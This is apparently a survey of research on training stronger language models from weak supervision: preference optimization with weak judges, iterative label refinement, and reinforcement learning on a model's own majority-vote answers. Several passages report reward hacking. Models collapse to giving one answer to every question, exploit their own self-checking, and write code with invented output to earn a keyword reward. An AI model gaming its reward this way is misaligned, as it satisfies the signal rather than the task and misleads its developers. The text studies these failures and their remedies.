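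The strong model first trained on all the weak solutions. It then sampled pairs of its own solutions, the judge marked the better one in each pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The researchers repeated this for several rounds on GSM8K, on writing database queries, and on following instructions while refusing unsafe requests. They kept only the 15% of judgements in which the judge was most confident. On GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model, using all the judgements instead lowered accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%.

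Fine-tuning on weak solutions made the strong model better than its supervisor, but DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered accuracy. When Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt replaced the weak judge on GSM8K with one that had access to the gold answers, DPO improved the same starting model. DPO could therefore correct some of the errors learned in fine-tuning, but only with reliable comparisons.

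They trace the failure to $\beta$, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. A pair loses most of its influence once $\beta$ times the difference between the two gains reaches about 2, because the factor $w$ in the DPO gradient has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. To reach that point, training has to multiply the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities by about 7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by nearly 500 million when $\beta$ is 0.1. A factor that large is possible because a solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

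A low $\beta$ therefore lets each comparison change the model a lot, including those the judge got wrong. A high $\beta$ limits the damage from those errors but also prevents the large changes needed to undo what the model learned from the weak solutions. In the experiments, a lower $\beta$ consistently gave better results when the judge knew the gold answers. With the weak judge, low values made the model worse, and only a narrow range of higher values gave any improvement.

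Loss functions designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tried three, and by the fourth round the best was about one point ahead of ordinary DPO on GSM8K. These methods usually assume that mistakes are random, but a weak judge tends to make the same mistake on similar questions.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports better results when 10% to 30% of the labels are deliberately flipped. Its method gives full weight to every comparison whose label matches the model's own preference and adjusts only the rest. This makes it poorly suited to labels the model generated itself, because the model's preference usually matches its own majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

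### Repairing the training set instead

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt proposed using the weak judge to correct the training set rather than to train the model directly. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

1. Split the questions and their current solutions into two halves, and fine-tune one copy of the strong model on each.
2. Have each copy write new solutions to the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would often repeat mistakes it had memorized.
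3. Where the new and current solutions differ enough (on GSM8K, where their final answers differ), ask the weak judge which is better.
4. Replace the current solution if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the solutions may change in a round, so if the judge approves more, keep the changes it is most confident about.
5. Fine-tune the original strong model from scratch on the updated set.

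Restarting avoids the dilemma over $\beta$. The new model can differ greatly from the previous one, and it inherits earlier mistakes only if they are still in the training set.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, with Gemma 2B as the weak model and Mistral 7B as the strong one:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of the strong model's solutions | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
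| DPO on pairs of a weak and a strong solution | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Label refinement beat ordinary DPO by about half a point after one round and nearly four points after four rounds. It also did better when Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, and on the database and instruction-following tasks. The 15% limit was a compromise, since a 5% limit improved the labels too slowly and larger limits made the results less stable.

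The judge was necessary even though it was unreliable. When the researchers replaced the same share of solutions in each round without judging them, accuracy fell on every task. Shi and colleagues also found that returning a model's new answers to the training set without filtering them usually lowered accuracy.

A drop in label accuracy may not be the whole reason. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the new solution would correct a wrong label on 30, replace a correct label with a wrong one on 15, and give the same answer as the old solution on the other 55. A judge that picks the better solution 60% of the time approves 18 corrections and 6 harmful changes. If 15 of these 24 changes are chosen at random and applied, the set gains seven or eight correct labels on average. Replacing 15 of the 100 solutions at random, without a judge, would still gain about two.

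Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt suggest the cause may be model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on uncurated model output. Another possible reason comes from the theory of Somerstep and colleagues, in which a model that rewrites a weak label treats that label as evidence of what the task requires. If the weak labels make the wrong reading of the task look likely, the rewritten labels keep the error.

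### People working under time pressure

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt repeated the comparison with people in place of the weak model. Online workers wrote replies to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and Llama 3 70B trained on these replies. Workers then spent between 30 seconds and a minute comparing each pair of replies. DPO and label refinement each used 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds, and refinement could change at most 10% of the replies per round.

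One instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest", a machine-learning method, but a worker described an unmapped forest in nature. During refinement, another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's reply was better for about a fifth of the instructions, though the share was lower in the second round.

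Label refinement improved the model in both rounds, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO with a high $\beta$ improved it slowly, while DPO with a low $\beta$ improved it quickly at first and then levelled off. DPO did better here than it had with the weak judge, probably because people can compare everyday replies fairly well even when rushed. The study therefore tests hurried writing more than poor judgement, and it provides little evidence about tasks that people cannot evaluate.

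### What this means for pairs marked by a vote

These results do not directly refute Yang and colleagues. DPO on pairs of a weak and a strong solution resembles their method, but here the weak model labeled which solution was better. In theirs, the strong model's majority answer determines this, and only if it has at least 60% of the votes. On GSM8K, that is probably much more accurate than using Gemma 2B's labels. Their model had also trained on filtered solutions, so it had fewer errors to undo.

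The strong model's majority vote is less reliable on MATH, and plain DPO also made Yang and colleagues' model worse there. This fits the explanation that DPO fails when too many comparisons are wrong, although plain DPO's lack of a fine-tuning term could also be responsible. A direct test would use the same majority vote both to mark pairs and to approve replacements in the training set.

Weak judges have done better with chatbot replies. Afzali and colleagues built on work by Tao and Li (2025), who found that DPO on a weak model's judgements sometimes matched or beat DPO on human judgements. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested Tao and Li's method on two sets of chat questions, where it raised the average score of Qwen2.5 7B from 35.2 to 43.5 and that of Llama 3 8B from 26.5 to 32.6. Developers had already trained both models to follow instructions, so DPO did not have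 to undo the effects of weak demonstrations.

### Pairs that combine different models

In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) took the preferred and rejected replies from different models. They trained a strong model, Llama2-70b, to be helpful and harmless, with three small models as teachers. The preferred reply was the teacher reply to which the strong model assigned the highest probability. The rejected reply came from a copy of the strong model trained to behave badly. The teachers also learned from the strong model between rounds. The loss combined DPO with a fine-tuning term.

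A separate reward model gave the strong model an average score of 49.4 after full weak fine-tuning, then 59.5, 67.4 and 67.9 after successive rounds of training on pairs. When the strong model wrote the preferred replies itself, its scores began to fall in the second round. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that pairs need material from another model.

Lyu and colleagues got much worse results when the rejected replies came from the weak teachers instead of the strong model. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, use the weak solution as the rejected one whenever it contradicts the vote. The tasks may explain the difference, since a weak solution in mathematics can contain a specific error for the strong model to avoid.

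*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also takes its preferred replies from a weak model, but generates them by comparing versions of that model from before and after preference training. At each step, it favours tokens that the training made more probable, which exaggerates what the weak model learned. The strong model first fine-tunes on these replies, then trains with DPO, using them as the preferred replies and its own as the rejected ones.

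| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the weak model's ordinary replies | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the contrastive replies | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the contrastive replies, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The scores are averages over the same two sets of chat questions. Using better replies for fine-tuning added 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Llama 3, and DPO on pairs added a further 4.7 and 4.9. Neither model's GSM8K accuracy changed by more than half a point, so the method improved the models' answers to chat questions but not their mathematics.

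## Long training runs on a model's own majority answers

In a two-stage scheme, the strong model takes a majority vote over its own answers once or twice. Other researchers have repeated the vote at every training step, hundreds or thousands of times. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes as fast as it would with gold answers. Then it often collapses, because the training rewards answers that match the majority even when the majority is wrong.

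### From pseudo-labels to rewards for agreement

The practice comes from self-training in classification and carries the same risk of confirmation bias. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied iterative self-training to written reasoning, with gold answers as a safeguard. The model wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached the gold answer. Where the model failed, they gave it the gold answer as a hint and had it try again. They fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that passed, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. This filter removed solutions with wrong answers but could still let through faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right one.

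*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model without gold answers, using solutions that reached the model's own majority answer. Prasad and colleagues later used majority answers to label contrastive pairs over two rounds of training.

In 2025, two groups used the majority vote to set the reward in reinforcement learning. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training. At each step, the model writes several solutions to every question in a small batch. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

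Suppose 20 of 32 solutions to the clip question end in 24, which is wrong, and 8 end in 72, which is right. Shafayat and colleagues' method compares each solution's reward with the average of the other 31. The reward is 0.39 above that average for a solution ending in 24 and 0.65 below it for one ending in 72, so the update favours the wrong answer. Once all 32 solutions end in 24, every difference is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

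A two-stage scheme sets its labels before each round of training and keeps them unchanged during the round. In TTRL and self-rewarded training, the model produces its own labels as it trains, so every update affects the next vote.

TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Inside Out* that TTRL raised the base version of Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC (an easier competition than the AIME) from 33.2% to 51.6%. Training with gold answers as labels raised the average to 78.7%, but those were the answers to the test itself, so that score is a poor estimate of accuracy on new questions. On AIME 2024, the vote share rose much faster with TTRL than with gold labels. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after the vote share had reached its limit.

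### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pre-training on mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on recent AIME and AMC problems. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When the model trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or on 919 older AIME problems, its own labels worked about as well as gold ones.

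The third set was DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Accuracy again kept pace with training with gold labels at first, but it peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about three quarters of the level that training with gold labels eventually reached. Accuracy then fell, and at the same moment the self-awarded reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. By step 1,200, the model gave the answer 1 to every question, along with incoherent text.

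A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every problem, since every solution then matches the majority. Training on MATH also collapsed, after more than two passes through the data.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked roughly halfway through the first pass and then declined. One pass takes about 1,090 steps at 16 questions per step, so the decline began before the model had trained on any question twice. Repeated training on the same wrong labels therefore cannot explain it. Training on the majority answers to some questions must have changed how the model answered others.

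A collapsing model may still be able to do the mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model trained on majority answers that is asked to simplify a nested fraction and add its numerator and denominator. The model correctly works out that 109 + 33 = 142, but in the next line gives the final answer as 0.

### Other rewards and other models

Replacing the vote with another measure of confidence does not prevent this. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3 1.7B on DAPO with five rewards that all came from the model. One was agreement with the majority, and the other four measured how confidently the model chose its tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five.

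The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led to repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and so lower the average entropy.

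He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, whether or not they are right.

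How soon a model collapses depends heavily on its earlier training. In He and colleagues' runs, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a version with supervised fine-tuning improved for a while before collapsing. Qwen2.5 1.5B collapsed by step 200. A model of the same size that had been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, stayed stable, with more than 80% of its self-assigned rewards matching those based on gold answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports similar differences with 1,024 training questions. Majority voting helped only a model specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5 3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps.

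He and colleagues propose using the time a model takes to collapse as a low-compute test of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with gold answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more. They say the test needs no gold answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which can't be measured without gold answers.

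### Why small datasets are safer

He et al. trained Qwen3 1.7B for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 DAPO questions, with 32 questions per step. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest run and about once in the largest, so a wide range of questions does more harm than repetition.

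There are two conjectures about why training on a small set stays stable. He and colleagues think that a small set only changes how the model answers those questions. Training on 32 questions moved the model's outputs about half as far from the original model's as training on 512 did. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, after which the reward gives it nothing more to learn from. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, and giving every question the same answer becomes an easier way to earn the reward than solving them.

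This makes TTRL on a short test safer than training on a large dataset. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

### When wrong majorities still help

Training on one problem rarely corrected the model's answer to it. He and colleagues took 25 MATH-500 problems and trained a copy of Qwen3 1.7B on each, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training made the copy more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

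The researchers then chose six problems on which the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, and again trained a copy of the model on each. These copies still learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. But those two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were already known to be problems on which more confidence leads to the right answer.

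In a larger and more convincing test, He and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each DAPO question, picked 32 questions on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes, and trained the model on those alone. One or two of the model's own labels were right in the first steps, and none were after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

Training on a wrong label can still reinforce habits that a correct solution needs and base models often lack, such as reaching a conclusion and stating it in the expected form. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3 4B scored 71.2% on MATH-500 but only 26.2% on the much easier GSM8K, so it was probably losing points for reasons other than weak mathematics. After training on majority answers to MATH problems, it scored 90.1% on GSM8K. Large early gains from self-made labels are therefore weak evidence that the labels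 are right.

### How correct answers disappear

Before a wrong answer takes over, the right one is often still common among the samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual MATH-500 questions while Llama 3.2 3B trained on them with TTRL. On questions where the model got worse or never succeeded, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never by the last third. The correct answer's share of the samples fell from 41.1%, while the majority answers were still changing, to 3.3% once they had settled.

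This loss is hard to reverse, because training cannot reward an answer that the model no longer produces. Once the model had started getting a question wrong, it rarely went back to answering it correctly.

Lin and colleagues also report that the Llama model got worse on more than half of the MATH-500 questions and learned to solve only 0.2% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the rise they report in its overall accuracy, from 43.9% to 52.1%. Accuracy on the questions that got worse fell by an average of 63 percentage points, which alone would have cut overall accuracy by more than 30 points. The overall accuracy figure may come from an earlier point in training than the count of questions that got worse. Stronger models got worse on far fewer questions, 13.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.8% for Qwen3 4B.

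The best evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO with majority labels, and accuracy rose and then fell sharply, as usual. The labels had been getting less accurate for some time before the fall. In a second set of runs, the researchers removed every majority label that didn't match the gold answer, and accuracy no longer collapsed. The model was still training on its own majority answers, so self-training is not harmful in itself. However, this filter needed gold answers, and self-training is supposed to work without them.

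### Labels from a slower model

One remedy is to take the labels from a model that does not change with every update. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues sampled answers to all the questions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the majority answers as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with labels from the changing model, and accuracy was about as good.

Zhang and colleagues tested two other sources of labels. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3 32B, rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. To match these labels, the model being trained has to give the same answer to both wordings. In the second, the labels come from a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. At each step, the teacher's old weights make up at least 99% of the average, so a sudden change in the student barely affects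 the labels.

Agreement across wordings was stable when the models trained on MATH but still collapsed on a 14,000-question version of DAPO. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to a rephrased question, so this check cannot rule out the worst outcome. The slow teacher was stable on both. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on DAPO:

| Source of the labels | Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
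|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 72.4 | 27.8 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| The model's own majority | 73.4 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 91.7 | 42.8 | 71.0 |
| Majority on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 88.0 | 46.0 | 70.6 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 94.0 | 49.8 | 78.6 |
| Gold answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 49.4 | 78.2 |

The slow teacher beat the model's own majority answers in every column. With the Qwen models, it also beat gold answers on GSM8K but trailed them by about six points on MATH-500, which has harder problems.

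### Easier questions, early stopping and early warning

Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO. They tried choosing these questions by the original model's accuracy, which requires gold answers, and by its vote share, which doesn't. With either method, training lasted three full passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as gold-label training on the whole dataset. The self-awarded reward soon settled at around 0.9, so the model may have had little left to learn. The researchers note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

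Stopping training before accuracy falls is even simpler. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so a small set of questions with gold answers is enough to find when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions.

Without gold answers, a developer could track how often the majority answers change. Lin and colleagues define the flip rate as the fraction of questions whose majority answer differs from the one at the previous step, and they found that it fell before test accuracy did. This signal is ambiguous, because majority answers also stop changing when a model settles on the right ones.

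Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to adjust training. They reduced the reward on questions whose majority answer kept changing, and gave a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. They also skipped some updates on questions that had once been contested but now had a dominant answer. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3 4B. The largest relative gain, 54% on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5 7B, amounts to fewer than three of the 30 problems.

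On some tasks, a model can check its answers instead of relying on the most common one. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find, but simple arithmetic is enough to check them, which isn't true of most written mathematics. Two Qwen3 models judged their own solutions and trained on those judgements. Around step 200, the models began to exploit their own checking and the judgements became less reliable, but the judgements then recovered and the models kept improving.

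### Buying a few true labels

Wang and colleagues allowed themselves gold answers to 20% of the questions and asked which ones to buy. Their measure of a label's value compares two sets of training signals for the same group of solutions:

$$\text{value of a true label} = \lVert A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert$$

Each $A$ lists the solutions' rewards after subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. $A_{\text{gold}}$ uses the gold answer to set the rewards, and $A_{\text{vote}}$ uses the majority answer. If the majority is right, the two lists are identical and the value is zero.

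Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, which wins the vote. If the other three are right, the vote rewards the five wrong solutions instead of the three right ones, and the value of a gold label is 5.7, the highest possible for eight solutions. If none of the eight is right, the value is 2.8, because the label would only cancel the misleading reward, and the model would have no right solution to learn from. Labels are therefore most valuable on questions where some solutions reach the right answer but a wrong answer wins the vote.

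A developer cannot calculate this value before buying the label. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. Their method keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, buys gold answers to the most valuable of the other questions and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests:

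| Training labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% gold at random, majority for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% gold chosen by true value, majority for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% gold chosen by the classifiers, doubtful questions dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All gold | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

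Getting guaranteed correct (gold) labels for a random fifth of the questions achieved almost nothing when the model also trained on majority labels. Training on the same gold labels alone worked better, because the wrong majority labels had cancelled out their benefit.

Dropping doubtful questions seems to matter as much as choosing which labels to obtain. A method that dropped them and used classifiers to estimate each label's value beat one that selected labels by their true value but kept every remaining majority label. With Qwen3 8B, the classifier-based method came within a point of training on gold answers for every question.

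### What carries over to one or two rounds

Yang, Ma and Liu filtered only once or twice, and their labels never changed during a training run. In the most similar long run, Shafayat and colleagues used stored votes from the original model, and training was stable. A two-stage scheme is therefore unlikely to produce a model that gives the same answer to everything.

A model can still learn errors from fixed labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested this by replacing a share of the gold answers to 2,048 questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, much like the labels a mistaken vote would produce. In most cases, 30% wrong labels did little harm. At 50%, Llama models got worse on mathematics and science, while Qwen models still improved with 70%. Of the answers that passed Yang, Ma and Liu's filter, about a tenth were wrong on GSM8K, and more than half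 were wrong on MATH when Llama2-7b was the weak supervisor. The comparison is rough, because their strong model was an older Llama and they used fine-tuning where this experiment used reinforcement learning, but it suggests that the share of wrong labels was low enough to do little harm on GSM8K but not on MATH.

A second round of filtering is riskier than the first, because the two models checking each other are then copies of the strong model trained on the same wrong labels. This round is one step of a process that leads to collapse when a model repeats it hundreds of times. Shafayat and colleagues' models also collapsed sooner on harder problems. Both points support Yang, Ma and Liu's decision to stop after one round on MATH.

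Keeping the original model's labels avoids the loop, but the model improves less. When Zhang and colleagues froze their teacher instead of updating it slowly, Qwen3 8B finished 2.6 points lower on MATH-500 and 5.6 points lower on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B finished 4.8 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.9 points lower on GSM8K.

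## Measurements of whether wrong self-made labels cancel or add up

Early in a run, training on majority answers often works about as well as training on gold answers, even though many majority answers are wrong. Two studies from October 2026 help explain why this works and why it can stop working. Each training update combines the effects of many questions, so wrong labels mostly cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions but add up if they push it in the same direction.

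### How updates from many questions combine

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights, that gives the direction in which to change the weights for the fastest improvement. Each question has its own gradient. Training adds up the gradients for a group of questions, called a batch, and then changes the weights once. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

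In an invented example, the correct update for each of 100 questions is one step east. Thirty-six questions have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds one step north or south. If the errors are unrelated, most cancel and leave about six steps, the square root of 36. The combined update goes 100 steps east and about six to one side, so its cosine with the correct update is 0.998. If every wrong label adds a step north, the combined update goes 100 steps east and 36 north, which is 20 degrees from the correct direction, a cosine of 0.94.

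A larger batch helps only if the errors are unrelated. With 10,000 questions and the same 36% error rate, 3,600 labels are wrong. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, leaving the update about 60 steps to one side, which hardly matters next to 10,000 steps east. Shared errors add up to 3,600 steps to one side, so the update is still 20 degrees off course.

### Comparing the majority update with the gold update

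Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured these directions in five language models. Each model wrote 16 solutions to every question, and the researchers computed a gradient for each solution. They combined the same gradients twice, once with rewards based on the majority answer and once with rewards from the gold answer, so any difference between the two updates came from the labels, not the samples.

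Gold updates from different questions point in somewhat different directions, because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions at random into two halves and compared the gold update from one half with the gold update from the other. This gave the best agreement that any labels could be expected to reach. They then compared the majority update from one half with the gold update from the other.

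The particular questions in each half add noise, which lowers all of these cosines. To remove its effect, the researchers calculated

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

$X$ is the cosine between the majority update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two majority updates. The corrected cosine $c_\infty$ estimates how closely the majority and gold updates would agree if the batch were unlimited. Because it is an estimate, it can be slightly above 1. For Llama 3.2 3B, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ were 0.360, 0.371 and 0.352, so $c_\infty$ is about 1.

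| Model | Gold and gold | Majority and gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. The margins for the two Llama models extend down to 0.92 and 0.94, so those models could still have a modest shared error.

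A question's own label had very little effect on how the model answered it. In the three models tested, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. In Qwen3 4B's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions used in the comparison. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on majority answers still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those questions.

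### Error rate and shared error

The majority update can be split into a part that points along the gold update and a part at right angles to it. Wilson and colleagues call the second part misdirection. Its length, divided by the length of the gold update, is $R$. In the invented example with 100 questions, $R$ is 0.06 when the errors are unrelated and 0.36 when they are shared. In general,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

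The batch has $B$ questions, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority answer. One question's gold gradient has typical length $s_g$, and the sideways error from one wrong label has typical length $s_e$. The symbols $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ measure how well directions match across questions, for the gold gradients and the errors respectively. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

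If $\rho_e$ is 0, misdirection fades as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If $\rho_e$ is above 0, misdirection never falls below a floor of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

In the example, every step has the same length and every gold gradient points east, so shared errors leave a floor of 0.36.

Real gold gradients are much less alike. Before Qwen3 4B was trained, the average cosine between two questions' gold gradients was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The small part they share still makes up most of the total once a batch has more than a few dozen questions. For the errors from majority labels, the average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

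Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold rewards on purpose, using Qwen3 1.7B. In one test, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true gold update:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the common rule |
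|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The common rule favours short solutions on every question, so its errors add up. With 30% of the rewards flipped by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the gold one. The result for random flips at 30% is noisy, and the researchers give no margin of error for it, but they also prove that random flips don't change the expected update's direction. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random shortens the expected update to 40% of its original length.

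Majority voting also produces fewer wrong rewards than wrong labels. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong and the most common answer appears in five of them, those five are wrongly rewarded, but the other 11 correctly get a reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start but 92% of the rewards were. They reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

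*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty rewards. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When every solution containing the word "python" earned a reward, the models learned to write code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The comparison between majority and gold updates leaves out questions on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because gold rewards give no gradient there. Majority voting still trains the model on many of these questions, including some it never answers correctly. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3 4B, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The hardest questions therefore add a lot of noise, but they do not clearly add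 a shared error.

### Why gold training still ends ahead

The two updates nearly match at each step, but the training runs reach different accuracies. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B once with majority labels and once with gold labels, using the same questions at every step. They measured accuracy by majority vote over 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. After 20 steps, it had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with gold labels.

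At step 20 of the majority run, the corrected cosine between the two updates was still 1.00. But this compares two possible updates to the same model at a single step, and small differences can build up over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap between the runs.

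Majority training corrected some wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct majority. Redrawing the samples without training would have changed only about five, so the model must have learned something from other questions that helped with these.

The training runs used a single model and lasted only 26 steps, whereas the collapses described earlier often took hundreds. A longer experiment in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of wrong labels. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on labels taken from the model's own wrong answers. The model's MATH-500 score fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, from 1.5 points below the gold-label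 score at 10% to 9.8 points below at 100%. With every label wrong, the model did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The error rate therefore still matters, because even if wrong labels cancel one another, they replace correct ones that the model would have learned from.

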